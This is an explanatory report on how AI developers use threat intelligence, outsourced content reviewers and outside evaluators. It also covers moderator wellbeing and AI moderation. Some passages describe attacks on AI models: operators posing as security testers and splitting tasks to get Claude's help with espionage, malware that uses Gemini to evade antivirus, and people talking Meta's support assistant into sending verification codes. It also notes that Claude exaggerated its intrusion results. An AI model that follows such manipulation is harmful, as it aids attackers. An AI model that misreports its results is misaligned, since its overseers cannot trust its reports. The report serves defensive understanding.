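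A developer has little choice but to get its list of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from outside, because it can't lawfully build its own collection of the images. Organisations such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in the United Kingdom maintain lists of hashes, which let companies recognise an image without holding a copy. US law requires online services to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC when they become aware of it.

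Hash matching can't recognise an image that nobody has catalogued, such as one newly generated with AI. Developers need classifiers to detect new material, and classifiers make more mistakes than hash matching does.

Hash lists work less well against malware than against illegal images, because someone sharing an illegal image wants that particular image, while a hacker can use a rewritten program just as well. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation, GTG-20006, that used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the program until it was no longer detected. Each new version would have a new hash, so the old hash would still be correct but would not match the new version.

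### How little do the feeds overlap?

If vendors saw most of the threats in their field, their lists would look similar. Two studies found that they don't.

Li and colleagues collected their 47 IP feeds and another eight feeds of file hashes between December 2017 and July 2018. They sorted the IP feeds into six categories, such as spam and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), to compare lists with the same purpose. Among addresses that scan the internet for weaknesses, 73% appeared in only one feed, as did 88% of addresses that try to guess passwords and over 97% of those in the other four categories. The pattern was much the same in data from 2016.

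They also compared the scanning feeds with a better record of scanning. The University of California, San Diego runs a "network telescope", a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Few people have a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so a computer that tries many in quick succession is probably scanning. Over three months the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses, and all the feeds together contained 1.7% of them. Even among scanners that contacted more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, the feeds contained only about 10%.

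Most of these feeds were free or cheap, so expensive ones might still have been better. Bouwman and colleagues could test this because one of them was an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two leading vendors. They had 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators from 2013 to 2018, and compared what the vendors had published about 22 groups that both claimed to track. On average, 2.8% of the IP addresses, 4.0% of the domains and 2.5% of the file hashes appeared in both vendors' data. The highest overlap was 21%, for one group's IP addresses. Four free feeds contained less than 1% of either vendor's indicators.

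When both vendors listed the same indicator, the second listed it more than a month after the first on average, though this is based on only 44 cases. *Can IOCs Impose Cost?* (Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues, 2025) found that one provider published its indicators 30 days after the attackers' activity peaked. Such delays matter to an AI developer because an attacker can open and abandon many accounts in a month.

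Newer studies have similar findings, but they used public data, so they don't replicate the comparison of paid feeds. *TIBlender* (2026) tested a system that collects indicators from social media. Over 31 days, each of six public feeds lacked between 83.0% and 99.6% of the system's indicators. But when the system and the feeds had found the same indicator, the system found it first only 18.7% of the time.

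*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) found that the free public reports of large security vendors added 29.6 percentage points of coverage to other free sources. The study didn't buy any paid feeds, but argued from the low overlap in the 2020 research that they would add little. That inference seems backwards, because if two feeds barely overlap, almost everything in the second is new to a customer who already has the first. The greater concern is that the two feeds together may still miss most threats.

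### How much do two feeds miss together?

Capture-recapture gives a rough answer. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many fish in the next catch have marks.

Suppose one feed contains 400 indicators, another contains 300, and 60 appear in both. The first feed then contains 20% of the second feed's indicators. If the second feed is a fair sample of all the indicators that exist, the first also contains 20% of the total, so the total is 400 ÷ 0.2 = 2,000. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two feeds' sizes divided by the number of indicators they share. Together the feeds contain 400 + 300 − 60 = 640 different indicators, so a customer who buys both gets 32% of the estimated total.

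The same calculation works for the two paid feeds. In a five-month sample from 2018, they shared 44 indicators, which made up 13.0% of one feed and 1.3% of the other, so the feeds contained roughly 340 and 3,400 indicators respectively.

| | Illustrative feeds | The two feeds in Bouwman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First feed | 400 | about 340 |
| Second feed | 300 | about 3,400 |
| Shared | 60 | 44 |
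| Estimated total | 2,000 | about 26,000 |
| Share the two feeds cover together | 32% | about 14% |

This estimate is not from the study. It relies on the strong assumption that an indicator's presence in one feed does not change its chance of being in the other, and that assumption fails for several reasons.

Copying between feeds inflates their overlap, which makes the feeds look more complete than they are. Li and colleagues found that 93% of one list of password-guessing addresses also appeared in a much larger list, but couldn't establish whether either had copied from the other. Galloway, Chang and colleagues study how material spreads more directly in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* (2026). They follow program files from one security company to the next by watching for watermarked network indicators.

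Attackers who are easy to detect make lists overlap, just as copying does. A computer that scans half the internet will end up on many lists, while a careful spy may be on none, so the overlap consists mostly of easy cases.

Specialisation, by contrast, makes the estimated total too high. If one vendor mainly protects European banks and the other mainly Asian governments, they will share few indicators even if each covers its own area well. False positives also inflate the estimate, because two vendors are unlikely to make the same mistake.

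The 14% could therefore be too high or too low, and the exact number is not reliable. But the telescope test, which doesn't need the independence assumption, also found that feeds missed nearly everything they were supposed to list. Developers therefore have reason to investigate a match, but can infer very little about an account's safety from the lack of one.

Buyers seem less troubled by this than one might expect. The professionals Bouwman and colleagues interviewed in 2019 mostly wanted to save their analysts' time, so they preferred small, carefully selected feeds with few false alarms. One interviewee said a paid source had negative value because his team spent so long investigating its mistakes. A bank had found a better way to choose vendors. It asked four of them about an attacker it had already observed. One knew nothing, one was wrong and two were right, and after repeating the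 exercise a few times the bank kept those two. An AI developer could test vendors the same way, using a group it has already investigated in its own logs.

### The developers' own teams

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have in-house staff who investigate misuse, and their public reports show how they combine the two kinds of evidence.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) covers a large extortion operation that used Claude Code (Anthropic's coding tool), a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud, and a criminal with basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware. The September 2026 edition covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including surveillance, scams and biological misuse. These are the most notable cases rather than typical ones, so they don't show how common each kind of misuse is.

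Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts identified through automated safeguards and the threat intelligence team's investigations. They scored each user's risk from 0 to 100, based on who the user appeared to be, how much the model had helped and how much harm could result. The score draws on Anthropic's classifiers and on internal and open-source threat indicators. They found that the share of users with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

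The GTG-20006 case shows what outside evidence can add to a developer's own logs. From the actor's use of Claude, Anthropic could describe the actor's tools and more than 20 organisations it had targeted. To identify the actor, Anthropic also drew on outside work, and it calls its attribution consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. Microsoft had also published a report two months earlier on the actor's method of attacking guests through hotel Wi-Fi.

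In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had together disrupted five state-affiliated groups using OpenAI's models. By October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since it started publishing such cases.

Unlike most AI developers, Google is also a major threat intelligence vendor. It owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for other companies, and VirusTotal, a database of suspicious files. In November 2025 its researchers reported on PROMPTFLUX, an experimental piece of malware that uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software won't recognise it. Such a request might look like an ordinary programming question in Gemini's logs, but the malware file shows what the request is for. Anthropic has no comparable business, and when its engineers connect their investigations to VirusTotal, they use a competitor's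 service.

### Which signals exposed GTG-1002?

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known of these cases. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into computer networks. It named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

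The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate alone. This let them launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. The pattern was visible in Anthropic's own records, which included thousands of requests at peak times, at several per second. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

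Anthropic doesn't mention an outside tip, and a threat intelligence feed probably wouldn't have helped much. GTG-1002 mostly used open-source tools that honest security testers also use, so file hashes wouldn't have distinguished the group from them. Guru and colleagues later found that the number of attack techniques it used, 30, wasn't distinctive either, since dozens of medium-risk users had used about as many. The group received the maximum risk score of 100 because of how it had chained the techniques together.

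Outside evidence probably mattered more once the investigation had started. Claude's output sometimes exaggerated its results and included claims to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so its account of a break-in wasn't reliable evidence that one had happened. Anthropic says that it validated the successful intrusions and notified affected organisations, but it doesn't say how much those organisations helped to confirm the intrusions. It also doesn't publish the evidence for blaming China. Such attribution often depends on matching servers or methods to those of a group that other investigators already know.

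Anthropic could see only GTG-1002's use of Claude, so it couldn't tell whether the group was also using other models. There was evidence that the group had handed its access to victims' systems to other teams. If those teams didn't use Claude, only the victims and their security vendors would be able to see their work.

One case is not enough to conclude that outside intelligence is unnecessary, because developers choose which cases to publish and may have promised not to reveal where a tip came from.

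### Buying intelligence and sharing it

A developer can also get outside information from other developers, who face the same kinds of abuse. Commercial vendors may not be watching for this abuse. The two vendors in the 2020 study wrote mostly about threats to governments, armed forces and financial firms, and a vendor has little reason to include jailbreaks in a feed designed for a bank.

Facebook's experience suggests that this gap can be large. The company runs ThreatExchange, a closed platform where hundreds of companies share threat data. Li and colleagues found more than 944,000 file hashes in its malware feed, and over 99.99% of them appeared in none of the other seven hash feeds they compared. Antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged only 12% of a sample from the feed. Some of the rest could be errors, but Li and colleagues suggest that many were threats aimed specifically at Facebook,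 such as malicious browser extensions, which other companies had little reason to notice.

Sharing between companies can also be faster than buying from a vendor. An interviewee at an oil and gas company told Bouwman and colleagues that his industry's network often had information before his paid vendors did. But the other companies have their own work to do, so what they share can be less complete. An analyst at a bank said a colleague elsewhere would send a few indicators or a short note, while a vendor provides a finished report with context.

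AI developers' main industry channel for sharing threat information is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The exchanges are private, so outsiders can't judge how much the companies share or how quickly. The companies have good reasons to hold back, since the best evidence is often in users' private conversations, and telling a rival about a successful jailbreak means admitting a weakness. But if a banned user moves from Claude to ChatGPT, only Anthropic and OpenAI have direct records of the accounts, one each, and neither can see the connection alone.

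Publishing a report reaches more defenders. Malpedia is a public malware library run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE. Its entry *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) files Anthropic's report under the group code GTG-1002 and links it to the September 2026 report, which it files under more than 30 other group codes. Investigators at different companies can then search for the same name. But the original report contained no list of indicators, so other companies couldn't use it to check their own networks for the group.

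Attackers can read published reports too. Commercial vendors usually vet their customers so that criminals can't easily find out whether anyone has noticed them. A developer that publishes a server address helps every defender who hasn't blocked it yet, but also lets the attacker know to stop using it.

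## What review work is outsourced, and how are its quality and its workers protected?

The review work that AI developers outsource is mostly one kind of decision, repeated many times a day. The best-documented task is reviewing content that a classifier has flagged, which TaskUs and Accenture do for OpenAI. TaskUs also reviews GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that customers build. Handling appeals is much the same work, except that a user has asked for a second review.

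Outsourced staff can also label data for classifiers, sorting examples into categories so that the software can learn to tell them apart. They can also do routine adversarial prompting, which uses known tricks for getting around a model's safeguards and leaves the search for new ones to expert red-teamers. The staff try each trick, vary the wording or the language, and record whether the model complies.

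Developers can outsource these tasks because they can write down most of what a reviewer needs to know. An outsourcing firm may also have staff who speak languages that the developer's employees don't, and can add people when the number of flagged items jumps.

### One flagged conversation

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a dozen text messages in which a named bank warns of a suspicious payment and gives a number to call. The user says the messages are for fraud-awareness training at a credit union. A fraud classifier still flags the conversation because the messages look exactly like the ones criminals send.

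Moderation software queues the conversation, usually by language and seriousness, and an outside firm may see it at this point. According to OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026), the moderation platform keeps samples of flagged content only during the review. The platform doesn't handle API content from customers who use zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI doesn't store their data.

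The reviewer applies a guideline, the developer's written instructions for that kind of case. A usable guideline breaks a rule like "no fraud" into questions that two reviewers working separately would answer the same way. For fraud, these include whether the text impersonates a real organisation and whether it asks the reader to call, pay or log in. In this case, both answers are yes, and the guideline doesn't mention training materials. The reviewer could escalate the case but marks it as a violation.

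The firm sends a small share of all decisions to a second reviewer, who doesn't know what the first one decided. This conversation is in the sample. The second reviewer believes the user and clears the conversation. Because the two reviewers disagree, the case goes to one of the developer's employees, who can look at the rest of the account. The employee finds a year of ordinary training materials for a credit union and clears the user.

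The developer's policy staff then add a rule about fraud-awareness training to the guideline, and the conversation becomes a labelled example. An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to use flagged conversations to train models for its safety team, so a reviewer's mistake can affect more than one conversation. If nobody had sampled this one, a classifier might have learned from the wrong label and kept flagging other people's fraud-awareness training materials.

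### Who does the work for which developer?

OpenAI has used TaskUs for content moderation since at least spring 2025, when its *Sub-processor list April 2025 update* (2025) named the firm. For individual ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers, the 2026 list mentions moderation only of web pages they create with ChatGPT Sites, so it doesn't show whether outside reviewers read flagged chats from ordinary consumer accounts.

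ConductAtlas's July 2026 copy of Anthropic's supplier list names no outside firm for content review. Anthropic's *Where are your servers located* describes safety-related review as an internal process that may take place in any country where the company or its affiliates operate. But Anthropic's job postings mention both process outsourcing and contractors who help with enforcement queues. These statements could be consistent if the contractors work inside Anthropic's own teams or if the outsourced tasks don't involve customer data, but the public documents don't show whether either is true.

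Google's posting for a vendor operations manager is evidence that it buys human review, but the posting doesn't show who supplies it. Meta has paid Accenture to moderate posts, but it didn't say which firms would lose work under its plan to use fewer outside moderators, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026).

### Measuring accuracy and agreement

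A developer can measure reviewers' accuracy with gold-standard items, which are cases its own experts have already decided. It mixes them, unmarked, into the queue and compares the reviewers' answers with the experts'.

Suppose a set of 1,000 gold items contains 100 real violations, and a reviewer flags 110 items, 80 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations, here 80 ÷ 110, or 73%. Recall is the share of real violations that the reviewer flags, here 80 ÷ 100, or 80%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.76. The reviewer has made 30 false flags and 20 misses, so overall accuracy is 95%. Accuracy looks much better than precision or recall because 870 of the 950 correct decisions were to clear harmless items.

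A developer should care more about precision when a flag leads straight to a ban, and more about recall when a missed item could help someone build a weapon. Either measure needs a large enough sample. On 100 gold items, a reviewer who is right 95% of the time will usually score between about 91% and 99%, so missing a 95% target by two points in one week is weak evidence of bad work.

Gold items are expensive because experts have to decide each one. It is cheaper to give the same items to two ordinary reviewers and measure how often they agree. Here, too, the simple percentage makes reviewers look more reliable than they are. Suppose the two review 1,000 items. Both flag 80, both clear 860, and each flags 30 that the other clears.

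| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| First reviewer clears | 30 | 860 | 890 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

They agree on 940 items, or 94%. But each reviewer clears 89% of items, so they would often agree even if they decided at random at the same rates. Both would flag an item about 1.2% of the time (0.11 × 0.11) and both would clear it about 79.2% of the time (0.89 × 0.89), so they would agree 80.4% of the time by chance.

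Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers fill:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.940 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The 0.69 is a fairer measure of these reviewers' agreement than the 94%, because they agreed on only 80 (57%) of the 140 items that at least one of them flagged.

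Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the reviewers still agreed on 94% of items but each flagged half the queue, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.88. A contract with a fixed kappa target can therefore penalise a vendor just because its queue contains few violations.

*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) gives a real example of how accuracy can mislead. It tested whether models could recognise reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves without hostility. WildGuard, a model built for moderation, was right 37% of the time, but its kappa against human labels was zero or negative. It almost never recognised a reclaimed slur, so it got its 37% by labelling nearly everything derogatory.

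Reviewers can have high agreement and still be wrong if they misunderstand a guideline in the same way. Gold items in the queue and kappa also can't reveal violations that the classifier never flagged, so somebody has to read a sample of unflagged conversations to find them. OpenAI says it shares content with its moderation vendors only when its models have flagged it, so employees presumably do this reading for the products on its list.

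### What happens when the contract rewards speed

Spence and DeMarco (2025) write in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* that moderators often have about 10 to 30 seconds for each decision. At that pace, an eight-hour shift without breaks would contain 960 to 2,880 decisions. A long chatbot conversation takes more time to review than a photo, so a speed target that suits social media may be far too fast for AI safeguards work.

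A hypothetical contract shows why vendors might hurry anyway. The developer pays a fixed price for each decision, and an hour of labour costs the vendor $8. Reviewers are right 94% of the time if they spend a minute on each item, and 88% if they spend 30 seconds.

| For 10,000 items | One minute each | 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 167 | 83 |
| Labour cost | $1,333 | $667 |
| Wrong decisions | 600 | 1,200 |

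Hurrying saves the vendor about $667 and causes 600 more mistakes. A contractual penalty of at least $1.11 per mistake could remove the incentive to hurry, but the developer can only charge for mistakes it finds. If it checks 5% of decisions, the penalty has to be about $22 per mistake found, which is more than 150 times the labour cost of a careful decision. Few vendors would accept that, so the developer probably has to check more decisions or stop paying for speed.

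An accuracy target doesn't solve the problem if violations are rare. In the kappa example, someone who cleared all 1,000 items without reading them would agree with either reviewer 89% of the time, so a vendor could meet an 85% accuracy target this way. It would fail a recall target, because it would find none of the violations.

### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

The best-known dispute over outsourced work for an AI developer involves Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Kenya. Billy Perrigo investigated it for TIME in January 2023. In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen workers read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech so that OpenAI could train a classifier to keep such text out of ChatGPT.

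OpenAI's contract paid Sama $12.50 an hour. TIME reported that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, or 11% to 16% of the contract rate. Sama gave a higher range of $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, and said the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders.

Workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said it was 70. A worker labelling 250 would have about two minutes for each passage, which might be as long as 1,000 words, while one labelling 70 would have nearly eight. Workers told TIME that counselling was rare and unhelpful because of the pressure to be productive. Sama said workers could see trained therapists individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets, and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

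In February 2022 Sama ended its work for OpenAI eight months early. It had begun a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for the company, and had delivered 1,400, some of which it had categorised as child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such material, there had been a miscommunication, and it hadn't opened those images. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop all work with sensitive content. Later that year, former workers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate.

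OpenAI is now more open about its suppliers. Anyone can look up which firms moderate content for its business products and in which countries. But the list leaves out the contract rates, wages and productivity targets that were disputed in the Sama case, so it doesn't show whether TaskUs's reviewers get a bigger share of the fee than Sama's did.

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors of a major technology company, with recruitment aimed mainly at India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. Nearly four in five earned the equivalent of $30,000 a year or less. On average, they worked about 33 hours a week and spent three hours a day on potentially distressing content. A second sample of 19 moderators in the Seattle area was better paid, with 58% earning at least $90,000, but spent more time on such content, averaging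 4.7 hours a day. However, 42% of the Seattle group worked directly for a technology company rather than a vendor.

### How much psychological harm does the work cause?

Three studies from 2025 measured moderators' mental health. The moderators reviewed posts, images and video rather than conversations with AI models, so the studies are only indirect evidence about AI safeguards work.

| Study | Participants | Design | Main result |
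|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, international sample | 166 moderators | One survey | 26% above the questionnaire's cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 49% above the cut-off for depression |
| Gauthier and colleagues, US sample | 19 moderators and 26 data labellers or technical support staff | Questionnaires and clinical interviews, repeated after three months | Five moderators above the PTSD cut-off, but one diagnosed by interview |
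| Spence and DeMarco | 160 of about 200 moderators at one company | One anonymous survey | 24% with moderate to severe distress |
| Savio and colleagues | 311 TaskUs moderators | Repeated surveys with no comparison group | Little change in secondary trauma over about a year |

Gauthier and colleagues also report a much higher PTSD figure, 47.8%, but it applies only to the 90 people in the international sample who reported a trauma serious enough to count towards a diagnosis. That figure represents 43 people, or 26% of the full sample.

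Even 26% may be too high, because a questionnaire only identifies people who might have the disorder. In the US sample, the questionnaire suggested PTSD in five of 19 moderators, but trained interviewers diagnosed it in one (5%). With so few people, the true rate could be several times higher or lower than 5%.

The evidence that moderators have more severe PTSD symptoms than other technology workers is mixed. Interviewers rated moderators' PTSD severity at an average of 4.9 on a scale that goes up to 80, against 0.04 for the comparison group. The difference is large by the usual statistical standard, but both averages are very low. The interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, and the comparison group's average is consistent with one worker scoring 1 and 25 scoring 0. On the questionnaire, which everyone filled in, the two groups didn't differ significantly.

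The evidence on depression is stronger. Interviewers found a current mood disorder about eight times as often among moderators as among comparison workers. The groups were small enough that six cases among moderators and one among comparison workers would be enough to produce that ratio, so the exact multiple means little. Moderators were also about twice as likely to have ever had major depression, though some episodes may have occurred before they took the job. However, 11% of moderators reported hazardous drinking, compared with 38% of comparison workers.

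Spence and DeMarco have the most representative sample, because 80% of the company's moderators answered. A high response rate matters because people harmed by their work may be more likely to answer a survey about it. Spence and DeMarco found moderate to severe distress in 24% of respondents, which is indeed lower than the 35% in an earlier anonymous online survey.

The two research teams disagree about whether the amount of exposure matters. Spence and DeMarco found that people who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.7 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than people who saw it less than monthly or weekly. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant link between symptoms and hours of distressing content per day. But their analysis controlled for how much moderators' intrusive memories upset them, which would hide part of the effect if exposure harms people by causing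 upsetting memories. Limits on daily exposure therefore still seem sensible, though neither study tested one.

### Which protections help?

TaskUs, one of OpenAI's two moderation vendors, has studied its own programme of training sessions to help moderators cope with stress. It ran the sessions in paid time, and attendance was 80% to 90%. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants' average score for secondary trauma, meaning distress from contact with other people's trauma, was 21.1 in the first three months on the job and 21.2 after roughly a year, on a scale from 10 to 50. Burnout rose slightly and resilience fell slightly.

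Savio and colleagues conclude that moderators in the programme weren't at significant risk of greater distress during the study. The results don't show whether the programme helped, because there was no group without the training and only 131 of the 311 people had data for the final stage. Everyone in the sample had also stayed for at least five months, so the study left out anyone who found the work unbearable and quit in the first few weeks. TaskUs also employed the researchers, although they didn't run the programme.

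Independent evidence on wellbeing services isn't much more encouraging. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used them had less secondary trauma than those who didn't, but did not differ significantly in general distress or wellbeing. About 61% of all participants said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40% thought it improved their mental health. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were more distressed. The distress may have caused the worry, but a counsellor who doesn't report to the vendor's managers would be a cheap precaution.

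Changing how content looks has better support. Savio and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which blurring or filtering images reduced moderators' negative feelings without slowing the work. This may not help much with text, which reviewers must read to judge. Showing moderators cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks to cheer them up was less successful, and those with over two years' experience reported more stress.

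Talking about the job may help too. In the international sample, moderators who had discussed their work with fewer people had worse symptoms of PTSD and depression. Vendors have to stop reviewers from revealing users' conversations, but a confidentiality agreement that stops reviewers from telling their families what they do could be harmful. Poor workplace culture was also associated with depression, though depressed people may judge their workplace more harshly.

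### Can models replace outsourced reviewers?

Meta's plans are the best documented. The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that language models had taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review. *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* (The Decoder) reports that Meta wants to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online) also limits the target to certain types, while *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Social Media Today, 2026) applies it to content review in general. The narrower version fits better with Meta's statement in March that the change would take a few years.

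In 2025, Meta said models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas" (WYSU, 2025). It now claims, based on tests since March 2026, that its systems make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. In earlier tests, Meta said, its systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. These relative figures mean little without a baseline. If reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong, 13% fewer errors would leave 8.7% wrong. Meta also ran the tests itself, and The Decoder reports that the change should save it billions of dollars a year, although Meta says its reason is quality.

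Independent tests are less favourable, but they mostly use models that companies can buy rather than Meta's internal systems. *Moderating Harm* (2025) gave three models the same YouTube comments and asked them to find cyberbullying. The table converts each model's precision and recall into errors.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Harmful comments missed per 1,000 | Harmless comments flagged for every 1,000 harmful ones |
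|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.887 | 0.841 | 159 | about 107 |
| Gemini | 0.767 | 0.875 | 125 | about 266 |
| Claude | 0.920 | 0.720 | 280 | about 63 |

These models are out of date, but a classifier's precision still depends on how common harmful comments are. Claude wrongly flagged only 2.2% of harmless comments, and it reached 92% precision on a test set where roughly a quarter of the comments were harmful. If only 1% were harmful, the same error rates would reduce its precision to about 25%, meaning about three in four flags would be wrong.

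*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found this problem in real tweets. No setting of any model gave both high precision and high recall, and GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision. Many of the errors were rude or aggressive posts that didn't attack a protected group. But the specialised models ranked most hateful posts near the top, which makes them useful for choosing which posts moderators should read first. In a simulation of moderators working this way, about 1,000 were enough to greatly reduce exposure to hate speech in German, while Arabic required at least ten times as many.

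That result makes it doubtful that reviewers can be replaced quickly in every language. Meta says its systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online and can adapt to local slang, but it hasn't shown that they are equally accurate in all of those languages. The number of languages a system accepts is a poor guide to its accuracy in each one.

Models also differ in which mistakes they make. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, failed to flag nearly a fifth of harmful content, while Llama-3.1-8B tended to flag everything. Test data can also overstate how accurate models are. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025), moderation models scored an average F1 of 0.92 on one set of machine-written examples. On a broader combined dataset, OpenAI's moderation model scored 0.77 and Meta's Llama Guard 0.74. AI developers moderate real users, whose sarcasm and coded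 language are harder to interpret than machine-written examples.

Models' mistakes should be compared with those of human reviewers, but few studies measure both. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared models with professional reviewers on content that advertisers might want to avoid. Gemini models matched or exceeded the reviewers' recall in two categories, but the study favours a hybrid system in which models filter first and people check the results. The case for a hybrid is at least as strong for an AI developer, because wrongly closing a business customer's account does more damage than wrongly hiding a post.

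Some Meta employees object to the pace. According to The Decoder, one told the Financial Times that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that there isn't enough oversight. The change has already led to layoffs, especially among outside contractors. Social Media Today points to another failure, in which people took over about 20,000 Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to send verification codes to a different email address. Meta says it has fixed the flaw. The incident shows that people will try to persuade a model to do things it shouldn't, which is a serious risk if a model also decides appeals. It doesn't show how accurately models moderate, because the assistant handled account support rather than content review.

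Employing fewer reviewers creates a less visible problem for Meta. Its models are trained on past decisions by human reviewers, so it will have fewer new decisions to train and test them on as guidelines and slang change. Meta will need some people to keep labelling ordinary cases, even where the model is usually right, or Meta won't notice when the model starts getting them wrong.

Meta intends to keep people for the most consequential decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. It also wants models to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, which could spare many reviewers from viewing it. But if the models handle the spam and the obvious cases and pass the ambiguous abuse to people, the remaining reviewers could see fewer but more distressing items each day.

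## How does an outside evaluator test what a model can do?

Capability evaluators usually start work before a model is released, unlike content reviewers, who judge what people have already done with it. A developer may postpone the release because of the evaluators' findings.

"Evaluation" can also mean red-teaming a model's safeguards or auditing the company's own conduct, including how it trains, deploys and oversees its systems. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for embedded evaluators to do all of this. A good result in one kind of evaluation is poor evidence about the others, since a model that refuses every question about pathogens may still be able to answer them, and a company with careful procedures can still build a dangerous model.

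The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three functions that outside evaluators can serve for a developer. In confirmation, they check the developer's own tests by rerunning them or by reviewing the methods and reasoning. In robustness assessments, they use their own methods. In supplementation, they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The Forum, whose members are AI developers, leaves it to developers to decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them.

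OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives an example of confirmation. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI had outside reviewers examine its methods and results, and changed the final procedure after their comments.

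### Threat model, scope and time

An independent test starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, what steps they would take, and which steps they couldn't manage without help. The evaluator then looks for tasks that match those difficult steps. For example, the nonprofit SecureBio, which tests models' biological capabilities, has a benchmark with tasks on designing DNA fragments, getting them past the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders, and assembling them with a laboratory robot. A general microbiology quiz would be easier to write, but a high score might only mean that the model can recall textbook material.

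The threat model also has to specify whom the model would be helping, because the conclusion can differ for novices and experts. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked biologists to work through their own scenarios and judge how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model tended to discuss dangerous topics conceptually while withholding practical details. SecureBio judged that this probably limits the help a novice gets, but that an experienced person could still benefit from the research direction. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes a broader shift in the organisation's work, from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities.

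The two sides then agree on the scope, meaning which versions of the model the evaluator will get, for how long, and what it may publish. The main standard for these terms is AEF-1, whose full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. SecureBio helped to write it through the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, and has adopted it. SecureBio explains how it applies the main parts:

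| Part of AEF-1 | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | It requests versions with and without safeguards, discloses which it received, and reports publicly if its access was inadequate |
| Minimal conflicts of interest | It takes no payment that depends on results, and discloses its funding or lack of funding |
| Analytic autonomy | It chooses the methods and controls the analysis and write-up of its public reports |
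| Transparent methods and results | It publishes the tests, tools, settings, scores and dates of access |
| Protection of sensitive information | It withholds hazardous details and trade secrets, and indicates whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions |

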